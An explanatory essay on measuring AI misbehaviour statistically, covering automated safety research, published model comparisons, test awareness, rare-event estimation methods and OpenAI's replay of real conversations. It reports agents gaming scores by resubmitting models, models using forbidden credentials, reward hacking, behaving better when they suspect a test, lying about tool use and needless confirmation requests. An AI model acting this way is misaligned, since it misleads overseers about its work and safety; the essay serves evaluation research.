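Anthropic compares the 85% with 20% for human researchers, which is the average for methods that six people proposed. This compares the best method from a long search with the typical result of people who had no chance to revise their ideas. The best automated method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

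Some of the agents exploited the noise deliberately. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Submitting one model ten times would raise its best score by about 1.5 standard errors on average, with no further training. Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

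Stronger evidence comes from data that played no part in the search. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the model trained with the leading method did better on it than the untrained model. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a clean test of the one they chose. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and grades the worst behaviour it finds. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation.

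In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, with the Petri score as the measure of success. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was no longer an independent check in this experiment, because the search had optimised for its score.

The study's check for lost ability was weak enough to miss a consistent decline. The program rejected a method only if the 95% interval for the trained model's score on an ability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 prompts, that allowed falls of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, and in five of them the fall was 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. No single fall was conclusive, but ten out of ten are very unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the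 check as ruling out a collapse, not as proof that ability was unchanged.

### What published comparisons can support

The same questions apply to the figures that companies publish about finished models. Help Net Security's report of Anthropic's sandbox test includes two models besides the three already discussed. Sonnet 5.5 used forbidden credentials or files in 5.1% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. The table compares each model with Mythos 5.2, whose rate was 3.1%. The calculations again treat the observed rates as the true ones.

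| Model compared with Mythos 5.2 | Its rate | Trials per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 120,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 1,540 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 48 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 17 |

The formula is rough for samples as small as 17, but a few dozen trials would certainly distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5. The test's more than 1,800 scenarios were also enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Sonnet 5.5. If the scenarios were independent, a difference as large as that between 3.1% and 5.1% would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

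Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 still cannot be ranked, because the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's rate runs from about 25% below Mythos 5.2's rate to about 50% above it. A buyer can, however, rule out either model being twice as prone to this behaviour as the other. These conclusions assume that the scenarios are reasonably distinct.

The security company Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker (2026) compares models from several developers. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a weakness in how its work is checked instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. If those are the true rates, detecting the difference takes about 340 independent trials per model.

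TechRadar gives the number of scenarios but not the number of runs. If every scenario had the same number of runs and each rate is a simple share of them, each scenario must have had at least 29 runs, or 725 for each model, because no smaller number gives both 0.8% and 4.1% after rounding. At that minimum, the counts would be 6 and 30. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the 725 trials for each model were independent.

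But the 29 runs of each scenario are unlikely to be independent. A model that cheated every time in one scenario, and almost never in the other 24, would have a rate of about 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. By the design effect, a correlation of 0.04 between runs of the same scenario would reduce the 725 trials to an effective 340, the number the comparison needs, and any higher correlation would leave too few. Publishing the count for each scenario would show whether the gap spans many scenarios or only a few. Until then, the result is good evidence about these 25 scenarios but weak evidence about reward hacking in general.

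Gray Swan's announcement names five models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the lowest rates, "between 0.7% and 9.5%". The two ends of that range are much further apart than many pairs of models that people try to rank, and about 94 independent trials per model would be enough to tell them apart. By contrast, the lowest rate of 0.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would differ by one run in 725.

### When a model recognises a test

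A model's measured rate of misbehaviour may be low partly because the model recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

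The possible effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of trials and never misbehaves in those. Then

measured rate = (1 − r) × rate when the model does not recognise the test

Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction r of trials and never misbehaves in those trials. If r is 50%, a measured misbehaviour rate of 3.1% corresponds to 6.2% in the remaining trials. If r is 90%, it corresponds to 31%. These are extreme cases, because a model can suspect a test and misbehave anyway, or behave well for reasons unrelated to the suspicion. What a model writes is also an imperfect guide to r, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

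A model can rank better than another only because it recognises more of the scenarios as tests. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 60% of the sandbox scenarios and Opus 5.5 recognised 40%, and neither misbehaved in those, their rates in the other scenarios would be 7.8% and 5.5%. Mythos 5.2 would then be the worse model, despite its slightly lower published rate. Running more trials would not reduce this error.

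If models learned to recognise honeypots as tests, that could also help to explain why training on honeypots lowered the honeypot rate and nothing else. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so the models could not have read about them. Thousands of similar training examples might still teach a model to recognise a honeypot. The model would then behave well whenever it noticed one, but would not improve on the wider assessment. A model that had learned only a narrow habit of resisting that kind of temptation, with no idea that it was being tested, would produce the same two results.

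Developers can at least avoid rewarding models for recognizing evaluations. When Chen and colleagues let their automated researchers work on larger models, they rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, even if it improved the safety score.

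## Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, ordinary sampling takes about 100,000 responses to observe it ten times. Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate such a rate from far fewer responses. Some make the misbehaviour more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Others extrapolate from prompts, or from states inside the model, that come close to causing it.

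### A two-outcome example

*Importance sampling* means drawing from a distribution in which the event is common and reweighting the results to recover its rate in the original one. Suppose a model can give only two responses to a prompt: a refusal, with probability 99.99%, or a harmful answer, with probability 0.01%. The tester samples instead from an altered model, called the *proposal*, which gives the harmful answer half the time. Each harmful answer then counts not as one event but as

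weight = (probability under the original model)/(probability under the proposal) = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002

Of 500 responses sampled from the proposal, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. The standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million responses for the same precision.

With a real language model, the tester can calculate the weight without already knowing the rate being estimated, which was the 0.01% in the example. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A tester with access to both models can therefore compute the response's probability under each. There are far too many harmful responses to add up all their probabilities, so the tester uses the weighted samples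 to estimate the sum.

### A less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues apply this to safety-trained models, one prompt at a time. They draw k responses from the proposal and calculate

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original model and the proposal, and h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, provided that the proposal can produce every harmful response the original can.

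Their proposal is the model under test with its internal activity shifted as it writes, so that it refuses less often. This takes no further training, and a setting controls the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces more harmful responses, but if those responses are unlike the ones the original model would give, their weights vary widely and so does the estimate. The ideal proposal would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Every weight would then equal the true rate, so a single sample would be enough, but nobody knows how to sample from this ideal proposal directly.

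Small differences also multiply over a long response. If the altered model gives every token in a response a probability 5% higher than the original does, the response's weight is about 1/1.6 after 10 tokens and 1/131 after 100. Angell and colleagues therefore let the altered model write only the opening. The original model writes the rest, which leaves the weight unchanged. They can also blend the two models' probabilities. To choose the settings, they sample responses from many randomly chosen versions on a tenth of the requests. They then pick the version most likely to produce the harmful responses they saw, counting each response in proportion to how often the original model would give it.

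They then compared 1,000 samples from the proposal with the 10,000 ordinary samples per request they had already collected for five models. The two sets of estimates mostly agreed. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and inventing facts, on 20 harmless but leading questions for each, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

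The comparison provides little evidence about rates much lower than that. It leaves out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. For a request with one harmful answer in 10,000, the reference figure is uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%. Direct sampling has not confirmed the method's smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one question.

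Even so, the estimates identify dangerous wordings. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 ordinary answers to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests.

### When the proposal misses a way of failing

An unbiased estimate can still be too low almost every time. Suppose the original model gives harmful answer A in 0.01% of responses and harmful answer B in 0.04%, so its true rate of harmful answers is 0.05%. The proposal gives A half the time but gives B only once in 100,000 responses. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, B never appears, and the tester reports a rate of about 0.01%, a fifth of the true rate, with a standard error of only 4.5% of the estimate. In the remaining tests B appears, usually once, with a weight of 40, and the estimate jumps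 to about 8%. These rare overestimates make the average over many tests correct, but they don't help a tester who runs the test once.

This could easily happen with a proposal that merely refuses less. It might answer directly, whereas the original model's rare failures might begin with a warning and then help anyway. Many of the harmful responses that Nazeri and colleagues found in safety-trained Llama models begin with a warning in this way.

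The standard error reflects only the responses that the proposal produced, so it cannot reveal a failure that the proposal missed. Ordinary samples can reveal one. In the example, 10,000 ordinary responses would contain five harmful answers on average, while the estimate implies one. Ordinary samples also give a valid upper bound when none of them is harmful. An importance sampling estimate of zero does not, because the proposal may never have produced the harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Angell and colleagues estimated zero for one question but 14% for a rewording of it.

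A judge's false alarms also inflate the estimate more here than in an ordinary test. If the proposal refuses half the time, each refusal has a weight of about 2, so one refusal wrongly flagged among 500 responses adds 0.4 percentage points.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer also needs to know about prompts that no tester has written, a few of which may be far riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst of these prompts will be. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. This probability is informative even when it is far below 1%, whereas sampling a single response usually shows only that the behaviour did not occur that time.

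The forecast relies on a regular pattern among the largest of these probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 1%, or 10⁻². The exponent has halved while the number of prompts has grown tenfold. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one of 32%. In general, if Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, the assumed law is

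−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants to be fitted. Taking logarithms again turns the curve into a straight line, with −log(−log Q) on one axis and log n on the other. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it.

To check such forecasts, the researchers needed far more prompts than an ordinary test uses. They had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then forecast the risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests from as few as 100. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling answers, because the calculation takes a single pass through the model. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts.

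| Quantity forecast | Error with the fitted tail | Error with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one event, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but a minority of forecasts account for much of it. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth, and that this share was 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that a large ratio made little practical difference, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

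The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a safety test, overestimating is usually better than underestimating. However, the overestimates tended to grow as the forecasts extended further.

One particular sentence does not represent all harmful answers well, so the researchers also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of how likely the riskiest prompt was to produce such an answer were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%. This method required at least 100 answers per prompt, or at least 100,000 for a test of 1,000 prompts. It also fails when the behaviour is so rare that none of the sampled answers shows it, because there is nothing to fit the forecast to.

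Importance sampling could supply the missing probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded requests and used a random 30% of them as the test set. They accurately predicted how likely the remaining 70% were to include a request above a given risk, using only the share of test requests above that risk and no fitted tail. This was easier than predicting real use, though, because the random split probably put different wordings of the same request in both sets.

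Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that would increase its own power. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, against 0.12 for the baseline. The method was less accurate when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a warning would be most useful. In those cases its error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

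### What can break the forecast

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the number of values grows. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a given model and set of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail produces the line. They chose it by analogy with pretraining, in which a model's errors fall in a similarly regular way as computing power increases, so the case for the law rests mainly on how accurate its forecasts have been.

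Even with the right family, the slope of a line fitted to only ten points can change noticeably with a different sample of test prompts. A small test may also not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

A worse problem arises when the test misses a separate type of dangerous prompt. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual format that reliably gets round the safety training. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about five. Attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers cause the same problem, because the method relies on later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts.

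The forecasts were also not precise enough for close comparisons. One experiment used them to predict which of two attacking models would find the riskier prompt on the same budget. The predictions were correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Accuracy was 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Sampling where failures concentrate

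If failures share a recognisable feature, testers can look for them among inputs that have it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied models that almost never fail at school arithmetic. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They turned problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. To filter out occasional slips, they took several answers to each problem and recorded a failure only if the majority vote was wrong.

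The remaining failures were concentrated on a few specific inputs. On one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved a recipe with exactly one part water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason. On another, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On the template where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, 81% of its failures involved the number 35.

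Kim and colleagues first sample every value equally often. Over ten rounds, they shift the sampling towards values that occurred in failures, then reweight the results as in any importance sampling. Here the two distributions are over problems, not responses, so the tester knows both exactly and needs no access to the model's weights.

They also draw 10% to 50% of the sample from the original, uniform distribution. With a 10% share, no problem can have a weight above 10, and failures that the search overlooked still appear at least a tenth as often as in an ordinary test. This limits the error from overlooking a kind of failure, although a small sample may still contain no examples of it. Angell and colleagues' method offers weaker protection because it blends distributions token by token, so the limit on the weight multiplies with every token.

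The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one template with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same template, the factor was 2.75 with 8 answers and 1.06 with 4. Most savings across models and templates were more than twofold, but in some cases there was no saving. The method helped least where failures were common and spread out, such as on a template that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time.

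The method's dependence on voting limits its use in safety tests. A user normally receives one answer, but a majority vote would remove a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 tries at the same prompt. Learned sampling suits misbehaviour that a model shows consistently in a few narrow circumstances. It also requires a list of possible inputs with known probabilities, which a template provides but real users' requests don't.

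The experiment shows that two models with nearly perfect scores can be told apart. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. By the sample-size formula, ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 problems per model to detect that difference, and Kim and colleagues used a million. When a model produced no failures to guide the search, they used the ordinary exact interval instead. After a million problems without a failure, the interval's upper limit is 0.00053% at 99% confidence.

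### Lower bounds that cannot be too high

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the true rate that, unlike a 95% interval from sampling, cannot be wrong by chance. They treat the possible responses to one prompt as a tree, where each branch is a token with a known probability. A program explores probable branches that may turn harmful, based on the model's internal activity. When the judge flags a partial response, the program adds that response's probability to a running total.

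If the program has found one harmful response with probability 0.002% and another with 0.001%, the model's rate is at least 0.003%, because any harmful responses it hasn't found can only add to the total. A poor search gives a bound that is too low to be useful, but still correct, and more searching can only raise it. The bound is guaranteed only if the judge is right about the responses it flags, and if a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever the model writes next.

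Nazeri and colleagues' method gives only a lower bound on how often a model produces harmful output. They still rely on the Clopper–Pearson interval for the upper bound, so their method can prove that a model sometimes produces harmful output but not that it rarely does.

The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with responses of up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Each experiment covered several sampling settings and took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. In most of them, the judge was a list of forbidden words. For one request to the 3-billion-parameter model, the sampled responses contained no event and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the rate, while the search established a lower limit of 0.00004%. Ordinary sampling would need millions of responses to find an event that rare.

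The bound can also be far below the sampled rate. For a request about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the 8-billion-parameter model gave a flagged answer in about 10% of samples (exact interval 2.7% to 23.5%), but the certain lower bound was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound was so low because the model could phrase a harmful answer in a vast number of ways, each very improbable. Even if every token has a probability of 80%, a particular 128-token response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so finding a few such responses adds very little to the bound.

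For the same reason, we can't use these bounds to rank models. On another request, the bound for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ when the researchers let it choose among its 20 most probable tokens instead of 10. Some of that rise may reflect a real change in the model's behaviour, but we can't distinguish this from a luckier search using only a lower bound.

### Estimating from a model's internals

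Importance sampling and tree search both have to find failures, and some failures may be almost impossible to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), therefore asked in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* whether a tester could estimate a failure's probability without producing the failure. They called this problem *low probability estimation*.

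The researchers tested the methods in a setting simple enough to check their estimates. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular, arbitrarily chosen token. The researchers ran each model on about four billion random inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs of the model, which would normally contain no example.

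The paper's best method based on model internals records the state of the last hidden layer in each run. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real states into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

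This method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling that searched for inputs did better still. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) acknowledged that methods that search for inputs were ahead, but argued that they would eventually fail. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to write documents that convince the model of the date, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. No search would find the failure if the model misbehaved only on inputs with a particular cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to calculate from an input but practically impossible to work backwards from.

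An estimator that examined the model's internals might do better. Hilton imagines a model that fails if three internal units fire together, where each unit detects one sign of the date, such as the president's name. A tester might see each unit fire separately and estimate the chance of all three firing together without writing an input that triggers all three. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate, which would extend the usual practice of training on failures testers found.

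Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested both approaches on the same small models and found faults in each. For the rarest tokens, the search for inputs often found nothing, so the estimate was zero, while the recombined states tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's output before scoring it, which a tester could not do in a real case.

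The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method keeps the internal states closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each step. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than recombination for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

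### The objection that it cannot scale

All of these results concern toy models and single tokens. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in an essay also called *Low Probability Estimation* that the problem may be impossible to solve at a realistic scale. One of his examples is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending through countless unlikely sequences of words, and no known method could add up their probabilities.

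A second difficulty is that the probability of failure depends on how people write prompts, which examining the model more closely won't reveal. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, they do so in two prompts in 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this limitation and aims only to estimate probabilities as well as the model "knows" them, a standard that Matolcsi could not make precise after a year of working there.

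Matolcsi is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, where they need only fall as the model improves. ARC recommends the essay and its two companions to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Hilton, too, said in the talk that trained models would be much harder than the randomly initialised networks ARC was then studying, because they contain far more structure. Someone who had returned to ARC later commented on one of the companions, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that the group had much clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of that essay's questions in 2026 than in 2025. The approach cannot yet provide a misbehaviour rate for any model that people use.

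### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. "Smallest rate tested" is the lowest rate, or for forecasts the rarest prompt, for which the researchers could check the result.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Smallest rate tested | Can it compare two models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a less safe proposal | Model weights | The proposal covers every important way of failing | About 1 in 10,000 for one prompt | Yes, prompt by prompt |
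| Forecasting from the worst prompts | Token probabilities, or at least 100 answers per prompt | The tail follows the fitted line, and future prompts resemble the test | The riskiest prompt in about 90,000 | Probably only if the gap is large |
| Learned sampling of inputs | Control over the inputs | Failures share a few input values | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes, on templated problems |
| Certain lower bounds | Model weights | The judge's flags are correct | No fixed limit, as the bound only has to be below the true rate | No |
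| Estimation from internals | Model weights | Parts of the internal state vary independently, or follow a fitted distribution | 1 in a billion, in models with up to four layers | Not tested |

Importance sampling is the most useful of these methods for comparing safety-trained models, but only when misbehaviour is very rare. Suppose the same tenth of prompts is risky for two models, and on those prompts one model misbehaves 0.05% of the time and the other 0.1%. Their average rates are 0.005% and 0.01%. With one ordinary response per prompt, detecting the difference takes about 470,000 responses from each model. If 500 weighted samples gave a nearly exact probability for each prompt, roughly 70 shared prompts would be enough, or 35,000 responses from each model. At rates a hundred times higher, ordinary repeated sampling of shared prompts needs only about 5,700 responses from each model, so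 importance sampling would add more work than it saved.

The calculation also assumes that the proposal covers both models' failures equally well. If it covered all of one model's failure probability but only half of the other's, two equally safe models would appear to differ by a factor of two. Both estimates would look precise, and more weighted samples would usually make the false difference look more certain. To guard against this, testers can draw ordinary samples from both models on the prompts with the highest estimated risk, where failures are common enough to count directly.

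## Evidence from real user traffic

A developer with a model already in use has a large sample of users' messages and can test a new model on them before release. This estimates how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use, rather than on prompts written by testers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI does this and compares the forecasts with how the released models behaved.

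### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It draws a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response, replacing the original. A judge labels that response for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast rate for that kind after release. Once the model is released, the same judge labels its real responses.

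OpenAI uses the same judge for the forecast and the outcome, so the judge's errors largely cancel when the two are compared. A forecast can therefore accurately predict the rate of flagged responses even if many of the flags are false, which can easily happen when misbehaviour is very rare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so the rates may not hold for those. The judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing tool results. GPT-5.4's measured rates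 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test using real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases gave 27 changes to predict. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

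The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the percentages suggest. The two methods gave different predictions for only five of the 13 changes, and the replays were right each time. A split of five to none has a p-value of 0.06, and three of the five cases concern the same category, extremism. Challenging Prompts recorded no extremist responses from any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction, while the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Without those three cases, the replays correctly predicted 9 of the remaining 10 changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

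For the 14 smaller changes, the replays predicted the direction correctly eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, hardly better than guessing. Some of these changes were so small that there was almost no direction to predict. Self-harm responses, for example, fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that identified the common ones would do well.

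Guessing that no rate will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the median error of this guess, calculated from the published rates, is also about 1.5. The replays came closer than the guess for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours: 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. They did slightly worse than the guess on the overall score the team had chosen in advance. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't use the replays only where they are better.

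The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
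| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replays predicted this almost exactly. The overall score gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so it depends heavily on a few of them. With only fabricated facts left out, the replays would have scored better than the guess.

OpenAI published its forecasts in advance, but only the first set came before GPT-5.4's release. That set, filed on 6 March 2026, did not significantly beat either the no-change guess (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the team made the replays more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. These appeared to beat Challenging Prompts clearly (p = 0.006), but the team then found two mistakes that had favoured the replays. One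 was in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and the other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, the p-value is 0.047 against Challenging Prompts and 0.66 against the no-change guess. Williams and colleagues don't treat the 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

### Errors that can cancel

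A replay can differ from real use in three ways. Users may start asking for different things. The earlier part of each conversation contains the old model's answers, which the new model would not have written and which shaped what the user said next. The replay may also run on different software, or with tools that return different results. For example, a web search today won't match one made in January.

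To separate these effects, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users and the earlier answers then match real use, so any remaining gap comes from the software and tools. The gap between that replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations gives the combined effect of changed users and older answers. The total error is the product of the two:

forecast/real rate = (replay on old conversations/replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations/real rate)

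Suppose the old conversations make a misbehaviour look half as common as it will be, and faulty tools make it look twice as common. These factors of 0.5 and 2 multiply to 1, so the forecast matches the real rate. Repairing the tools would then make the forecast less accurate, lowering it to half the real rate. Williams and colleagues found that such errors did partly cancel, so the exact match for violent wrongdoing in the table doesn't show that either factor was close to 1.

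Software and tools caused the largest errors. Without those errors, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three flagged responses if OpenAI replayed all of its roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. The real rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the gap. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and ChatGPT's software, and it has since fixed that difference.

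Changes in how people use a model also affect misbehaviour rates. For a typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which they had not done.

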